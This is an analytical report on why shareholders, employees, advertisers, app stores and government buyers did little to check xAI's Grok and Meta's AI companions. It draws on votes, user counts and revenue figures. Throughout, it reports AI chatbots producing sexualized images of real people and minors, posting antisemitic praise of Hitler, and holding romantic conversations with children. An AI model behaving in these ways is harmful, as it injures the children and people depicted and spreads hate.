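Meta's shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg either, but they can much more easily put a question to the company. Ten shareholder proposals were on the ballot for the annual meeting of 27 May 2026, including one from an individual investor, John Chevedden. Meta also has more of the usual oversight structures than SpaceX. Eleven of its twelve directors count as independent, as do all the members of the committee that handles pay and nominations, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect every director.

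Of the ten shareholder proposals, one asked for a report on making child safety part of executives' pay, and another concerned an assessment of data protection in Meta's AI chatbots. The board opposed all ten, and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that they all failed. *Meta AGM Results* recalculates the votes without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he voted all of them with the board.

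| Proposal | Support | Support without Zuckerberg's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Disclosing votes by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The child safety proposal would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Nearly nine-tenths of the other votes went against it, nine months after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules. Some shareholders may have thought that Meta had done enough by taking its AI characters away from teenagers in January, or may have disliked the proposed remedy. Changing executive pay was an odd remedy because it would have affected Zuckerberg's subordinates much more than him. He takes a salary of $1, no bonus and no new shares.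 The chatbot proposal was about data, so votes against it are weak evidence of what shareholders thought of romantic role-play.

By contrast, 85% of the votes from shareholders other than Zuckerberg supported a plan to give every Meta share one vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* suggests phasing this in over about seven years. Outside shareholders seem to want the power to overrule Zuckerberg, but few were ready to use it over child safety. Replacing him with a board that answered to them might therefore have changed less than his critics expect.

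### Staff who objected

Employees are better placed than shareholders to stop a launch because they know about it beforehand. They can also leave, which hurts a company that competes for scarce engineers.

xAI had few people whose job was to object. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that its safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. In January 2026 CNN reported that three employees who had worked on safety had announced their departures in the weeks before the outcry over sexualized images, without giving reasons. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had recently held a meeting at which he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool. The departures may have had nothing to do with that meeting. Either way, when a safety specialist leaves, there is one person fewer to object to the next launch.

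Some of the sharpest public criticism of xAI in July 2025 came from researchers at its competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to release Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. Barak acknowledged he worked for a competitor but said competition was not the issue. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 the next month, perhaps partly because of this criticism. In the meantime, however, it had released Grok Imagine with its "Spicy" setting.

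Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has given the most detailed account of an internal warning. Kim joined in 2024, later led work on research tools for Grok, and sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. His complaint concerns discrimination and information about weapons of mass destruction. It also alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba tried to avoid safety testing required in the European Union and preferred releasing a riskier model to releasing one that performed worse.

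Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports his claim that Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law and put safety processes in place. These are untested allegations from one side of an employment dispute. If they are true, a low w at the top does not explain this episode, because Musk asked for caution and Ba disregarded him. Musk still chose who ran xAI, and a more independent board might have found out whether anyone was carrying out his instructions.

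In the suit it filed against Musk and his companies on 1 December 2026, New Mexico alleges more broadly that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to producing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The state also alleges that management dismissed or ignored the warnings (Faisal, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, 2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok (The Express Tribune, *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

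Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's press release does not date the warnings. If they came before the December 2025 launch, they would mean that xAI knew the risk and launched anyway. Warnings in January would show only that the company was slow to correct a problem that was already public. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues about similar warnings from safety teams at X, which makes the allegation more plausible, unless the state is relying on the same reporting.

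Senior safety officials at Meta had put their objections in writing, so a shortage of safety staff can't explain what happened there. They could make a case to Zuckerberg, but he made the decision.

### What the safety frameworks covered

A written rule could in principle stop a launch even when staff cannot. Both companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test their most capable models for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta says that if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes described in the framework, it will stop development until it has reduced the risk. xAI's framework, from August 2025, mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI.

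Neither company's framework set a threshold for sexual images of real people or for romantic conversation with children, so Grok Imagine and Meta's companions could have met every threshold and still done the harm they did. There is a reasonable case for keeping these frameworks narrow, since a document about mass casualties loses force if it also has to cover sexualized images, but other rules then have to address everyday harms. Meta used its Content Risk Standards, which permitted the romantic conversations. xAI relied largely on the system prompt and on filters, which it could loosen without passing any published test.

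### Should a large owner be more careful?

Defenders of founder control can reasonably reply that an owner with a large stake bears much of any loss, while a hired manager mostly risks other people's money. On this view, Musk should be among the most careful executives in the world. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offering price, so a scandal that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost him roughly $8 billion on paper.

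The arithmetic supports part of this argument. In the example from the beginning, the company expects to lose 130 from a lax launch and gain 100, for a net loss of 30. An owner with a fraction f of the company bears f × 30 of that. An owner who cares only about money will hold back whether f is 13.5% or 100%, because the launch loses money in either case. The size of the stake matters only if the owner also gets something from the launch that other shareholders do not share, such as political influence or the satisfaction of beating a rival. If that private benefit is worth B to the owner, the launch goes ahead when

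B > f × 30

B has to be worth only about 4 for Zuckerberg, who has 13.5%, nearly 14 for Musk, who has 46%, and 30 for a sole owner. A large stake therefore does make it more expensive to pursue a personal aim at the company's cost. A hired executive with 0.1% of the shares would lose almost nothing on them, but the risk of being fired usually keeps such an executive careful.

The argument is weaker when the owner's personal aims are strong. Musk says an AI trained to be polite at the expense of the truth is dangerous. Someone who sincerely holds that view may accept a very large loss for it, and may be right to do so.

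Great wealth makes such aims matter more relative to money. Losing or gaining $8 billion would change very little about how Musk lives, so wealth by itself does not change how much financial losses matter relative to gains. It makes both matter less relative to B, which does not shrink as the owner gets richer.

A long horizon can make an owner either more or less careful about reputation. Klein and Leffler's model implies that a firm with a long future should guard its reputation if damage lasts, because it has more years of income to lose. But if customers forget a scandal within months, an owner who isn't selling can wait for the share price to recover. Musk had in any case agreed not to sell any SpaceX shares for 366 days after the offering. A patient owner also values profits from a market that may take ten years to develop almost as much as profits today. Zuckerberg seems to have thought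 about companions this way when he brought up Snapchat and TikTok. Meta's board defends the two classes of shares by saying they let the company "focus on the long term".

An owner may also misjudge the loss. An owner who expects a scandal to cost 20 when it will cost 260 will go ahead with the launch however large their stake is, and is less likely to be corrected if the people who disagree have left.

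xAI was much more permissive than Meta about sexual images of celebrities, even though Musk holds the larger stake. This suggests that a large stake is not enough to make a company cautious. The comparison is loose, because it involves only two companies and Musk's 46% stake is in SpaceX, which did not yet own xAI when Grok Imagine came out.

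## What users, advertisers, app stores and government buyers did

Shareholders could not restrain Musk or Zuckerberg, but neither man can force people to download an app, buy an advertisement or sign a contract. How those counterparties reacted determines L, the loss a scandal causes in the product itself. Some left, some threatened to, and many stayed, with or without complaining. Those who left cost the company money right away, but a threat matters only if managers believe it.

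### Grok's users

The firmest figures come from SpaceX's share filing. Monthly accounts using Grok's AI features rose 31%, from about 89 million at the end of December 2025 to 117 million at the end of March 2026. Paying Grok subscribers rose from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million. The December count dates from two days after xAI added image editing to X, and the March count from nearly eleven weeks after the mid-January restrictions, so the two counts span nearly the whole scandal.

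These figures somewhat overstate Grok's popularity. SpaceX counts accounts rather than people and acknowledges that some may be fake. The March subscriber total also includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic tier missing from the December total. The paywall of 8 January may also have led some people to subscribe, but it applied to X's premium plans, which grew only from 4.1 million to 4.4 million. Still, X and Grok subscriptions brought in $177 million more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

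Estimates from outside firms give more detail about those months. AIgazine's *Grok AI sees 29% user surge and 43% download jump* reports figures from Similarweb, which estimates app and website traffic. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports later Similarweb figures. Social Media Today reports download estimates from AppMagic.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
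|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 47 million (December) | 60 million (January) | AIgazine |
| App downloads | 11 million (December) | 16 million (January) | AIgazine |
| App downloads | over 20 million (January) | 8.3 million (April) | Social Media Today |
| Daily users of the app | 13.9 million (March) | 12.2 million (April) | Aaj News |

The two firms disagree about how many downloads there were in January, but both report a high number. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that the app was rising in both stores while critics were calling for its removal.

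Downloads peaked in January, when coverage of the images was heaviest, and fell by nearly 60% by April, after xAI had restricted the image tool. People disgusted by the images would presumably have left in January, so some of the later decline must be newcomers who had come for a feature that no longer worked. On this reading, xAI lost more users by restricting the tool than it did from the scandal. If so, that part of the decline measures part of G, the gain from weak safeguards, and is weak evidence about L.

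There are other explanations for the decline. People who were curious about Grok in January didn't need to download it again in April, which would explain why daily use fell by only 12% from March to April. Competitors were also growing. Grok fell from second among chatbots in daily app users in January to fifth in April, behind Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among others.

The scandal also did not create all of January's growth. Similarweb estimates that January was Grok's fourth consecutive month of growth. Fortune (2026) cites data from Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, that put Grok's share of the chatbot app market at 1.6% in January 2025 and 15.2% a year later. The July 2025 posts, midway through that year, evidently did not stop the rise.

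The evidence for July itself is more limited. The app-data company Appfigures estimated that Grok's daily iPhone revenue roughly quadrupled in the days after 9 July, which rules out a mass departure of customers. But xAI had just released Grok 4 and would soon release Ani, so the estimate can't be used to work out how many customers the antisemitic posts drove away.

Grok's main weakness seems to be retaining users. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X app data* found that Grok's global daily use rose 56% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, but that many users left. The rate at which users left X had risen for eight straight quarters. That trend began well before July 2025, so Grok can't have started it, though a run of scandals may have kept it going.

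Later financial results are little help in judging whether Grok gained users. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. The segment includes computing capacity leased to other AI companies, so its revenue could grow this much without any increase in Grok's users.

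### Meta's users

Meta does not publish usage figures for its AI characters, so outsiders can't tell how many people stopped talking to them after Reuters published parts of the Content Risk Standards on 14 August 2025. Meta first said in May 2025 that more than a billion people a month use its assistant, and it repeated the figure that October. Its apps together had 3.48 billion daily users in June 2025 and 3.54 billion in September, according to its quarterly results.

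A modest loss of users would not show up in a figure rounded to a billion. Similarweb estimated that daily users of the separate Meta AI app more than tripled between mid-September and mid-October, to 2.7 million. But that increase may reflect the feed of AI-made videos Meta had just added, which is unrelated to companions.

A few people left publicly, including the musician Neil Young, who stopped using Facebook that August, citing the chatbots' conversations with children. Most parents had a harder choice because the assistant is built into apps that families use to keep in touch. A parent who objects to it has to take away the whole app or put up with the chatbot.

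The largest known loss of users came in January 2026, when Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters. The teenagers had not chosen to leave; Meta made the decision five months after the scandal, with a trial approaching.

### The advertisers who left X

Advertising contracts on X are typically short-term and cancellable, according to SpaceX, so advertisers can leave almost at once. Many left before the controversies over Grok. Some stopped buying ads after Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and cut its moderation staff. In November 2023, Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the campaign group Media Matters reported that X was showing major brands' ads beside pro-Nazi content. IBM, Apple, Disney and others paused their advertising within days.

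MediaPost gives X's advertising revenue before the takeover, and SpaceX's filing gives it for the years after.

| Year | X's advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion |
| 2023 | $2.32 billion |
| 2024 | $1.73 billion |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion |

SpaceX attributes the fall of $595 million in 2024 to "the loss of advertising partners for X". By then X was earning about 62% less from advertising than in 2021. Part of that decline was due to the takeover disrupting X's sales staff and its relations with agencies, rather than to reputation. But counterparties can clearly impose a large L when they leave, and xAI's owner had seen this happen before Grok posted about Hitler.

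The experience did not make Musk more cautious. At a conference in November 2023, he told the departing advertisers, in obscene terms, to stay away. If he meant it, w was low even for a loss he could see in the accounts.

X also tried to deter advertisers from leaving by going to court. It sued Media Matters that month. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, and several large companies, including Mars, CVS and Unilever, claiming that they had organized an illegal boycott. Within days, the federation closed its brand-safety initiative, through which advertisers had coordinated their standards, saying the group lacked the money to fight the case. X dropped Unilever from the suit that October and added other companies in 2025. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026, a year and a half after the initiative closed.

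That history helps to explain why advertisers reacted so little to Grok. X's advertising revenue rose by $116 million, or about 7%, in 2025 despite the July posts. The advertisers most sensitive to extremist content had already left. Some of those who returned may have feared a lawsuit more than appearing beside such content. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that X had warned several companies to buy advertising or be sued.

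Linda Yaccarino, whom Musk had hired as X's chief executive to win advertisers back, resigned on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's antisemitic posts. She gave no reason, and press reports indicated that she had already been planning to leave.

In the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of Grok's sexualized images, X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million from a year earlier. That is about a fifth of its 2025 quarterly average of about $460 million. SpaceX attributed the decline to an overhaul of its advertising platform, which it said hurt sales "for a short period of time during the rebuild".

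There is some reason to believe this explanation. False statements in a share filing expose a company to lawsuits, and in the same filing SpaceX did attribute the 2024 fall to advertisers leaving. But a technical fault that is already fixed is a much more comfortable explanation to give new investors. The rebuild and the scandal also overlapped, and SpaceX did not publish monthly figures that could separate their effects. If the scandal caused the whole $100 million loss, the loss would be noticeable but smaller than the $177 million that subscriptions added in the same quarter.

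### Why Meta is hard to boycott

More than a thousand companies agreed to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020, after civil rights groups, including the ADL, called for a month-long boycott over the network's handling of hate speech. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, when Unilever announced that it would stop advertising, and recovered within two weeks. Revenue in the third quarter, which included the boycott, was 22% higher than a year earlier.

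Facebook had about nine million advertisers at the time, and the hundred largest accounted for 16% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020. If all hundred had left for a month and nobody had replaced them, the company would have lost 16% of one month's revenue, or about 1.3% of a year's.

The actual loss would be smaller, because Meta sells its advertising by auction. In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what the second-highest bidder offered. Suppose three companies bid $10, $9 and $8 to reach a certain group of users. The first wins and pays $9. If it joins a boycott, the second company wins and pays $8. Meta has lost its best customer for that space but only $1 of revenue. (The real auction also considers how likely each user is to respond, but the principle is the same.)

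This protection depends on having many bidders. If there are only two, at $10 and $4, the winner pays $4. If the winner leaves, the other bidder pays only the minimum the network sets. X has far fewer advertisers than Meta and has relied more on large brands, so each departure hurts it more.

Small advertisers also have little reason to join a boycott. A shop that spends $500 a month on Instagram may get most of its customers there. Leaving could ruin the shop but would barely affect Meta, which had revenue of about $201 billion in 2025. Large consumer brands can move their budgets to television and wait. They also worry more about what appears next to their names, while the shop wants sales, which it can measure.

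During the 2020 advertiser boycott, Zuckerberg told staff that Facebook would not change its policies in response to a threat to "a small percent of our revenue", and he predicted that the advertisers would soon be back.

No boycott the size of the one in 2020 followed the Reuters articles of August 2025. Meta's revenue rose 26% to $51.2 billion in the third quarter of that year. Advertisers had even less reason to leave than in 2020, because a romantic conversation with a chatbot is private and nobody could photograph a brand's advertisement beside it.

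### What investors did, and what one share price cannot show

Meta's shares rose slightly on 14 and 15 August 2025, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was almost unchanged on the first day and fell on the second. Meta's shares lost about 2% on Monday 18 August, but technology shares generally had a poor week, and Meta was also reported to be reorganizing its AI division.

One company's share price over a few days is much too noisy to establish that investors did not care. If Meta's shares ordinarily move by about 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, only a movement of around 3% would stand out clearly. Meta was worth nearly $2 trillion, so a fall of that size would mean a loss of nearly $60 billion. Investors could have expected the chatbot scandal to cost Meta $10 billion without any visible effect on the share price.

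Studies of corporate misconduct deal with this problem by averaging across many cases, because random movements in different companies' shares tend to cancel out. The pollution research by Karpoff and colleagues covered 478 cases, which makes the noise in the average about 22 times smaller than in a single case. Two companies and a handful of scandals are too few for this method.

Even a precise measurement of the change in Meta's share price would combine several effects. A fall could reflect expected fines as well as lost business. Investors might also have learned that Meta was pushing companions harder than they had realized, and some may have thought that was good for profits. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the chatbots' sexual role-play in April, so part of the news was already known.

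xAI was private during both scandals and had no daily share price, which leaves its fundraising. On 12 July 2025, four days after the antisemitic posts, the Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. Musk controlled both companies, so this says little about what an independent investor would have done. xAI's lenders had already committed themselves. The filing lists $3 billion of secured notes at 12.5% interest, an expensive rate that dates from before the posts and so reflects other worries about the company.

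On 6 January 2026, while Grok was publishing hundreds of thousands of sexualized images, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. The investors included Fidelity, Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, none of which Musk controls. None of the investors publicly backed out, though most had probably agreed terms before the image tool went live on 29 December, and withdrawing so late might have meant breaking a promise.

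Investors in SpaceX's public offering in June were buying rockets and satellite internet along with Grok. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) reports that the shares rose from $150 at the start of trading to a peak of $225.64 in mid-June, then closed at $125.33 on 4 August, below the offering price. By then the company had lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The report attributes the fall to nervousness about AI spending and uncertainty over how to value the company. The timing of the fall alone doesn't show that investors were judging Grok.

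### Apple and Google

App stores can do more damage than individual users or advertisers. If Apple removes an app, people who already have it can usually keep it, but they get no updates, and in most countries new users have no other easy way to install it on an iPhone. Google has less control over Android phones, because users can install apps from elsewhere. Grok would also have remained available on the web if both stores had removed it.

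In January 2026 Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google and asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan urge Apple and Google to remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes their warning that inaction "would undermine your claims in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple has long defended its control of the iPhone by arguing that this control protects users, so leaving Grok in the store put Apple's reputation at risk. The senators also contrasted the companies' inaction with their quick removal of apps used to report the movements of immigration agents.

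Neither company removed X or Grok. Apple's actions became public only in April, when NBC News obtained its reply to the senators. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix, warned that it could remove the app, and accepted a later version. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app "remained out of compliance".

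AI Forensics had found the same gap between X and the app. Apple pressed xAI about the app, where bad publicity was having less effect, and threatened a penalty that xAI could not ignore. Apple's threat probably achieved more than users and advertisers combined, although regulators were also pressing xAI, and nobody has published enough of the correspondence to separate their effect from Apple's.

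Apple's private warning served as a correction, but it did not deter the launch. Apple's rules already prohibited such material, and xAI released the tool anyway, perhaps because it doubted that Apple would remove an app of that size. The outcome would not have changed that view. By keeping the warning private, Apple also lost the chance to deter other developers.

Apple may have had legal reasons to be cautious about removing Grok. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple favored ChatGPT in its app store. Removing Grok five months later, even for a good reason, would have given Musk's lawyers another argument.

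### Government buyers

On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok posted praise of Hitler, the Pentagon announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. The posts did not stop xAI's award, but it must have been in preparation for some time, so it does not show that officials approved of them.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, shelved a planned agreement with xAI after the posts, according to Wired. The White House then told it in late August to bring Grok back, Wired reported. That makes the agency one of the few counterparties that dropped Grok, if only for some weeks. In September it announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.

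Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Public Citizen and about thirty other advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that a chatbot with its record did not meet the administration's demand for neutral and accurate AI. Neither effort succeeded. On 12 January 2026, Hegseth said that Grok would soon be running on the Pentagon's networks. Two days later, X announced that it would block image edits that undress real people.

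The government contracts brought xAI little money directly. The federal agreement charged each agency 42 cents, and $200 million was the most the other contract could pay. The contracts were worth more as an endorsement xAI could show other customers and as a way to get government staff used to Grok.

xAI had lost control of its own chatbot's instructions twice in eight weeks, which raised a broader worry about it as a government supplier. A department might reasonably reply that the July failure came from X's version of Grok and that it was buying a different product. Federal staff would use Grok for documents and analysis, under their own instructions, and would not post its answers on X. That reply addresses the July failure but not the broader worry about xAI.

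For the Pentagon, a supplier's restrictions on use could even be a disadvantage. In February 2026 xAI agreed to let it use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved to cut it off, and Anthropic lost government business that winter.

### Disney and Anthropic

Disney objected in April 2025 after The Wall Street Journal found that one of Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations in the voice of Kristen Bell as Anna from the film *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorized such a use of its characters and demanded that Meta stop immediately. It had announced in 2023 that it would stop advertising with X, but it made no such announcement about Meta.

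Disney's complaint was about its own property, which fits the finding by Karpoff and colleagues that markets punish harm to counterparties much more than harm to third parties. Unlike the children in the conversations, who had no brand or contract, Disney had a brand to protect and a copyright claim to protect it with. Parents may still associate Anna with Disney after they have forgotten which company made the chatbot.

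In May 2026, Grok's owner, SpaceX, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and in June it made a similar agreement with Google, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts Anthropic's price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At that rate, seven weeks of payments exceed X's advertising revenue for all of 2025.

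Less than a year earlier, an Anthropic researcher had called xAI's release of Grok 4 "reckless". Renting computing power from SpaceX doesn't really contradict that criticism. Anthropic was short of capacity, its customers never see Grok, and Grok's posts don't affect how the chips run Claude. Anthropic sells AI partly on its reputation for safety and could have decided that the association was too embarrassing, but it evidently needed the capacity more.

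## Whether damage to one product spreads to the rest of the company

Anthropic rented computers from SpaceX despite Grok's record, so in that case the damage did not spread. In the inequality, s is the share of a company's other business that a scandal destroys. In the worked example, reputation no longer restrained the company once s fell below 7%.

Owning many products can also make a company less careful, because profits from healthy products can pay for a damaged one.

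### Brazil's freeze on Starlink

In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian financial assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, and barred it from financial transactions. The court acted over X's alleged violations of Brazilian law. SpaceX did not own X at the time, as it pointed out to investors, and the two companies were connected only through Musk. Brazil also blocked X that year for defying a judge's order and lifted the ban once the company relented, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

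A court wanted to put pressure on X, and it could reach money that Starlink, another of Musk's companies, had in Brazil. The damage spread because the two companies had a common owner, and it did not require a common name or common customers. The theory of shared brands explains such damage through customers who see one bad product and think worse of another, which did not have to happen here.

This exposure is legal rather than reputational, but a careful owner would still take it into account. It existed before the merger of February 2026, but the merger weakened Starlink's best defense, which was that it belonged to a different company.

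Fines can spread damage in a similar way. SpaceX told investors that governments increasingly base fines on global revenue. The European Union's data-protection law, for example, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. SpaceX's combined revenue for 2025 was $18.7 billion. If a regulator counted all of it, including revenue from rockets and satellites, the maximum fine for a violation involving Grok would be about $750 million.

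### How to read SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX warned investors in its June 2026 share filing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes present "heightened risks, including reputational harm". It mentioned nonconsensual images, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it could sell the products. It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries into Grok and X, "which has occurred in the past".

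US securities law requires companies to tell investors what might go wrong, and a warning also helps protect them if investors later sue. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include any plausible risk, so this warning does not by itself show that SpaceX expected Grok to hurt the rest of the company. The same list covers anti-satellite weapons and the possibility that a market for asteroid mining never develops, and SpaceX states there that it makes no claim about how likely any of these events are. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the third quarter, SpaceX adds that discussing a risk does not indicate that it has occurred.

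The warnings are better evidence of what managers knew. By the spring of 2026, managers knew these modes could harm the company's reputation, and they kept both anyway.

The warnings provide much less evidence about s. Most of the harms they describe would fall on the AI business or on X. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether regulators might shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. If they banned only Grok, the loss would count toward L. Banning Starlink as well would cost SpaceX far more, but it would also cut off the internet service of the government's own citizens, so the threat is probably credible only in an extreme dispute.

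SpaceX also considers Musk's presence good for its reputation. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) quotes the company's warning that losing Musk could "negatively impact our reputation and relationships with customers, partners, and other stakeholders".

### What happened to Tesla

The best evidence that an owner's conduct can hurt a separate business comes from Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many sales Tesla lost in the United States because of Musk's politics. Its data end in April 2025, before Grok's extremist posts, so the results concern Musk's behavior and not the chatbot's.

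The economists used each county's monthly registrations of electric and hybrid cars and its votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Tesla had other problems after 2022, such as aging models and new competitors. Those problems should have affected Democratic and Republican counties about equally, whereas anger at Musk should have been concentrated in Democratic ones. The economists therefore checked whether the difference between the two kinds of county changed after October 2022, when Musk finished buying Twitter.

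Tesla was already gaining faster in Democratic counties before October 2022, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. One solution was to assume that this trend would have continued. Per 10,000 vehicles on the road, monthly Tesla purchases in a wholly Democratic county had been rising by about 0.15 cars a month relative to those in a wholly Republican one. After October 2022, they fell by about 0.05 a month relative to the Republican county. This change of 0.2 accumulated each month, so after 30 months the Democratic county was buying about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the earlier trend implied.

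The other solution was to compare Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. This works even if the old trend would not have continued, as long as, without Musk's politics, Democrats and Republicans would have changed their preference for Teslas over those other cars in the same way. The data from before October 2022 support that assumption.

The first method gives a loss of 1.02 million sales through April 2025, equal to 67% of the Teslas actually sold in that period. The second gives 1.26 million, or 83%. In the first method, other electric and hybrid cars gained about 98 sales for every 100 that Tesla lost.

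Industry analysts told Axios that they were skeptical of the size of the effect (*Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds*, 2025). Tesla sold about 671,000 cars in the United States in 2023, its best year there, but the estimates imply that it would have averaged at least a million a year without Musk's politics. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even more and was building the capacity. But a plan to make cars doesn't show that people would have bought them, and the first method extends a trend from Tesla's years of rapid growth, so the true loss may be well below a million cars. Both methods also found a turn against Tesla in Democratic counties, which is harder to dismiss.

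So s can be large even when the owner is the only connection between two businesses. But Tesla was unusually exposed because Musk had offended its most loyal customers, who could easily buy another electric car. Musk's politics also stayed in the news for years, while each of Grok's scandals was at its height for a few weeks.

### Customers who can't easily leave

A scandal drives away only the customers who object to it and can switch to a rival. Suppose that 20% of customers object. If four in five of them can switch, the company loses 16% of its customers. If only one in ten can, it loses 2%, which is too little to restrain the company in the worked example. These numbers are invented, but Tesla resembles the first case, and much of what SpaceX and Meta sell resembles the second.

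SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025 and describes itself as a leader in the launch market. A satellite operator that wanted to avoid it would have to find room on another rocket, which might take years. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion. They can cancel contracts at will, but an agency that dislikes Grok can avoid using it without cancelling its other contracts with SpaceX. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* cites a Reuters review of federal records for 2025, which found more than 400 uses of AI with a named supplier. Three involved Grok or xAI, and 234 involved OpenAI. Grok became widely available to agencies only that September, so its late arrival may explain the low figure better than its reputation does.

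Starlink customers in cities can often switch to fiber, which SpaceX acknowledges may be cheaper or more reliable there, but farms beyond the reach of cable have fewer options. Starlink grew quickly during the quarter of Grok's sexualized images, from 8.9 million subscribers at the end of 2025 to 10.3 million at the end of March 2026. Its average monthly revenue per subscriber had fallen from $86 to $66 in a year, and lower prices may have attracted enough new customers to hide some cancellations. In the third quarter Starlink added 1.6 million consumer subscribers, while analysts had expected 2.29 million, according to Gerut. Nothing connects that shortfall to Grok, and revenue from the business still rose 69% from a year earlier.

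WhatsApp's users stay because their friends and relatives are there, even though other messaging apps are free and work well. Someone who leaves a ten-person family group in protest loses contact with the group, while Meta has only one fewer user. Even if five members object, each may wait for the others to leave first.

Separate names also limit the damage. Many people can use Starlink without thinking about Grok, and WhatsApp and Instagram have kept their own names under Meta. But Meta put the company name on its assistant, Meta AI, and SpaceX has changed xAI's name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. Headlines now link SpaceX to Grok too. When states sued over Grok's images in November, The Daily Beast ran Thompson's *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images* (2026).

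In Cabral's model, a firm risks its reputation on a new product when it expects most of its profit to come from that product. SpaceX seems to be in that position. It told investors that its products could address markets worth $28.5 trillion, of which about $26.5 trillion was in AI. Gizmodo called the estimates absurd, but they suggest that SpaceX wanted investors to see it as mainly an AI company.

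SpaceX says some competitors are investing heavily in their own satellite networks. Customers who stayed with Starlink reluctantly could leave once they have an alternative.

### Profits that pay for a damaged product

SpaceX's accounts show how much its AI business has cost and how much its other businesses earned. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from the share filing. For the third quarter, Gerut gives the Starlink and company totals, and CFi.CN's *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026) gives the AI result.

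| Operating profit or loss | 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $4.42 billion | $1.19 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Space | −$0.66 billion | −$0.66 billion | about zero |
| AI, including Grok and X | −$6.36 billion | −$2.47 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Whole company | −$2.59 billion | −$1.94 billion | $2.79 billion |

SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025. Apart from the $2 billion that SpaceX reportedly agreed to invest in xAI, Starlink's profits were not available to pay xAI's bills, and xAI depended on outside investors and lenders. SpaceX later combined the two companies' accounts for that year, which makes it look as if Starlink covered about 70% of the AI loss.

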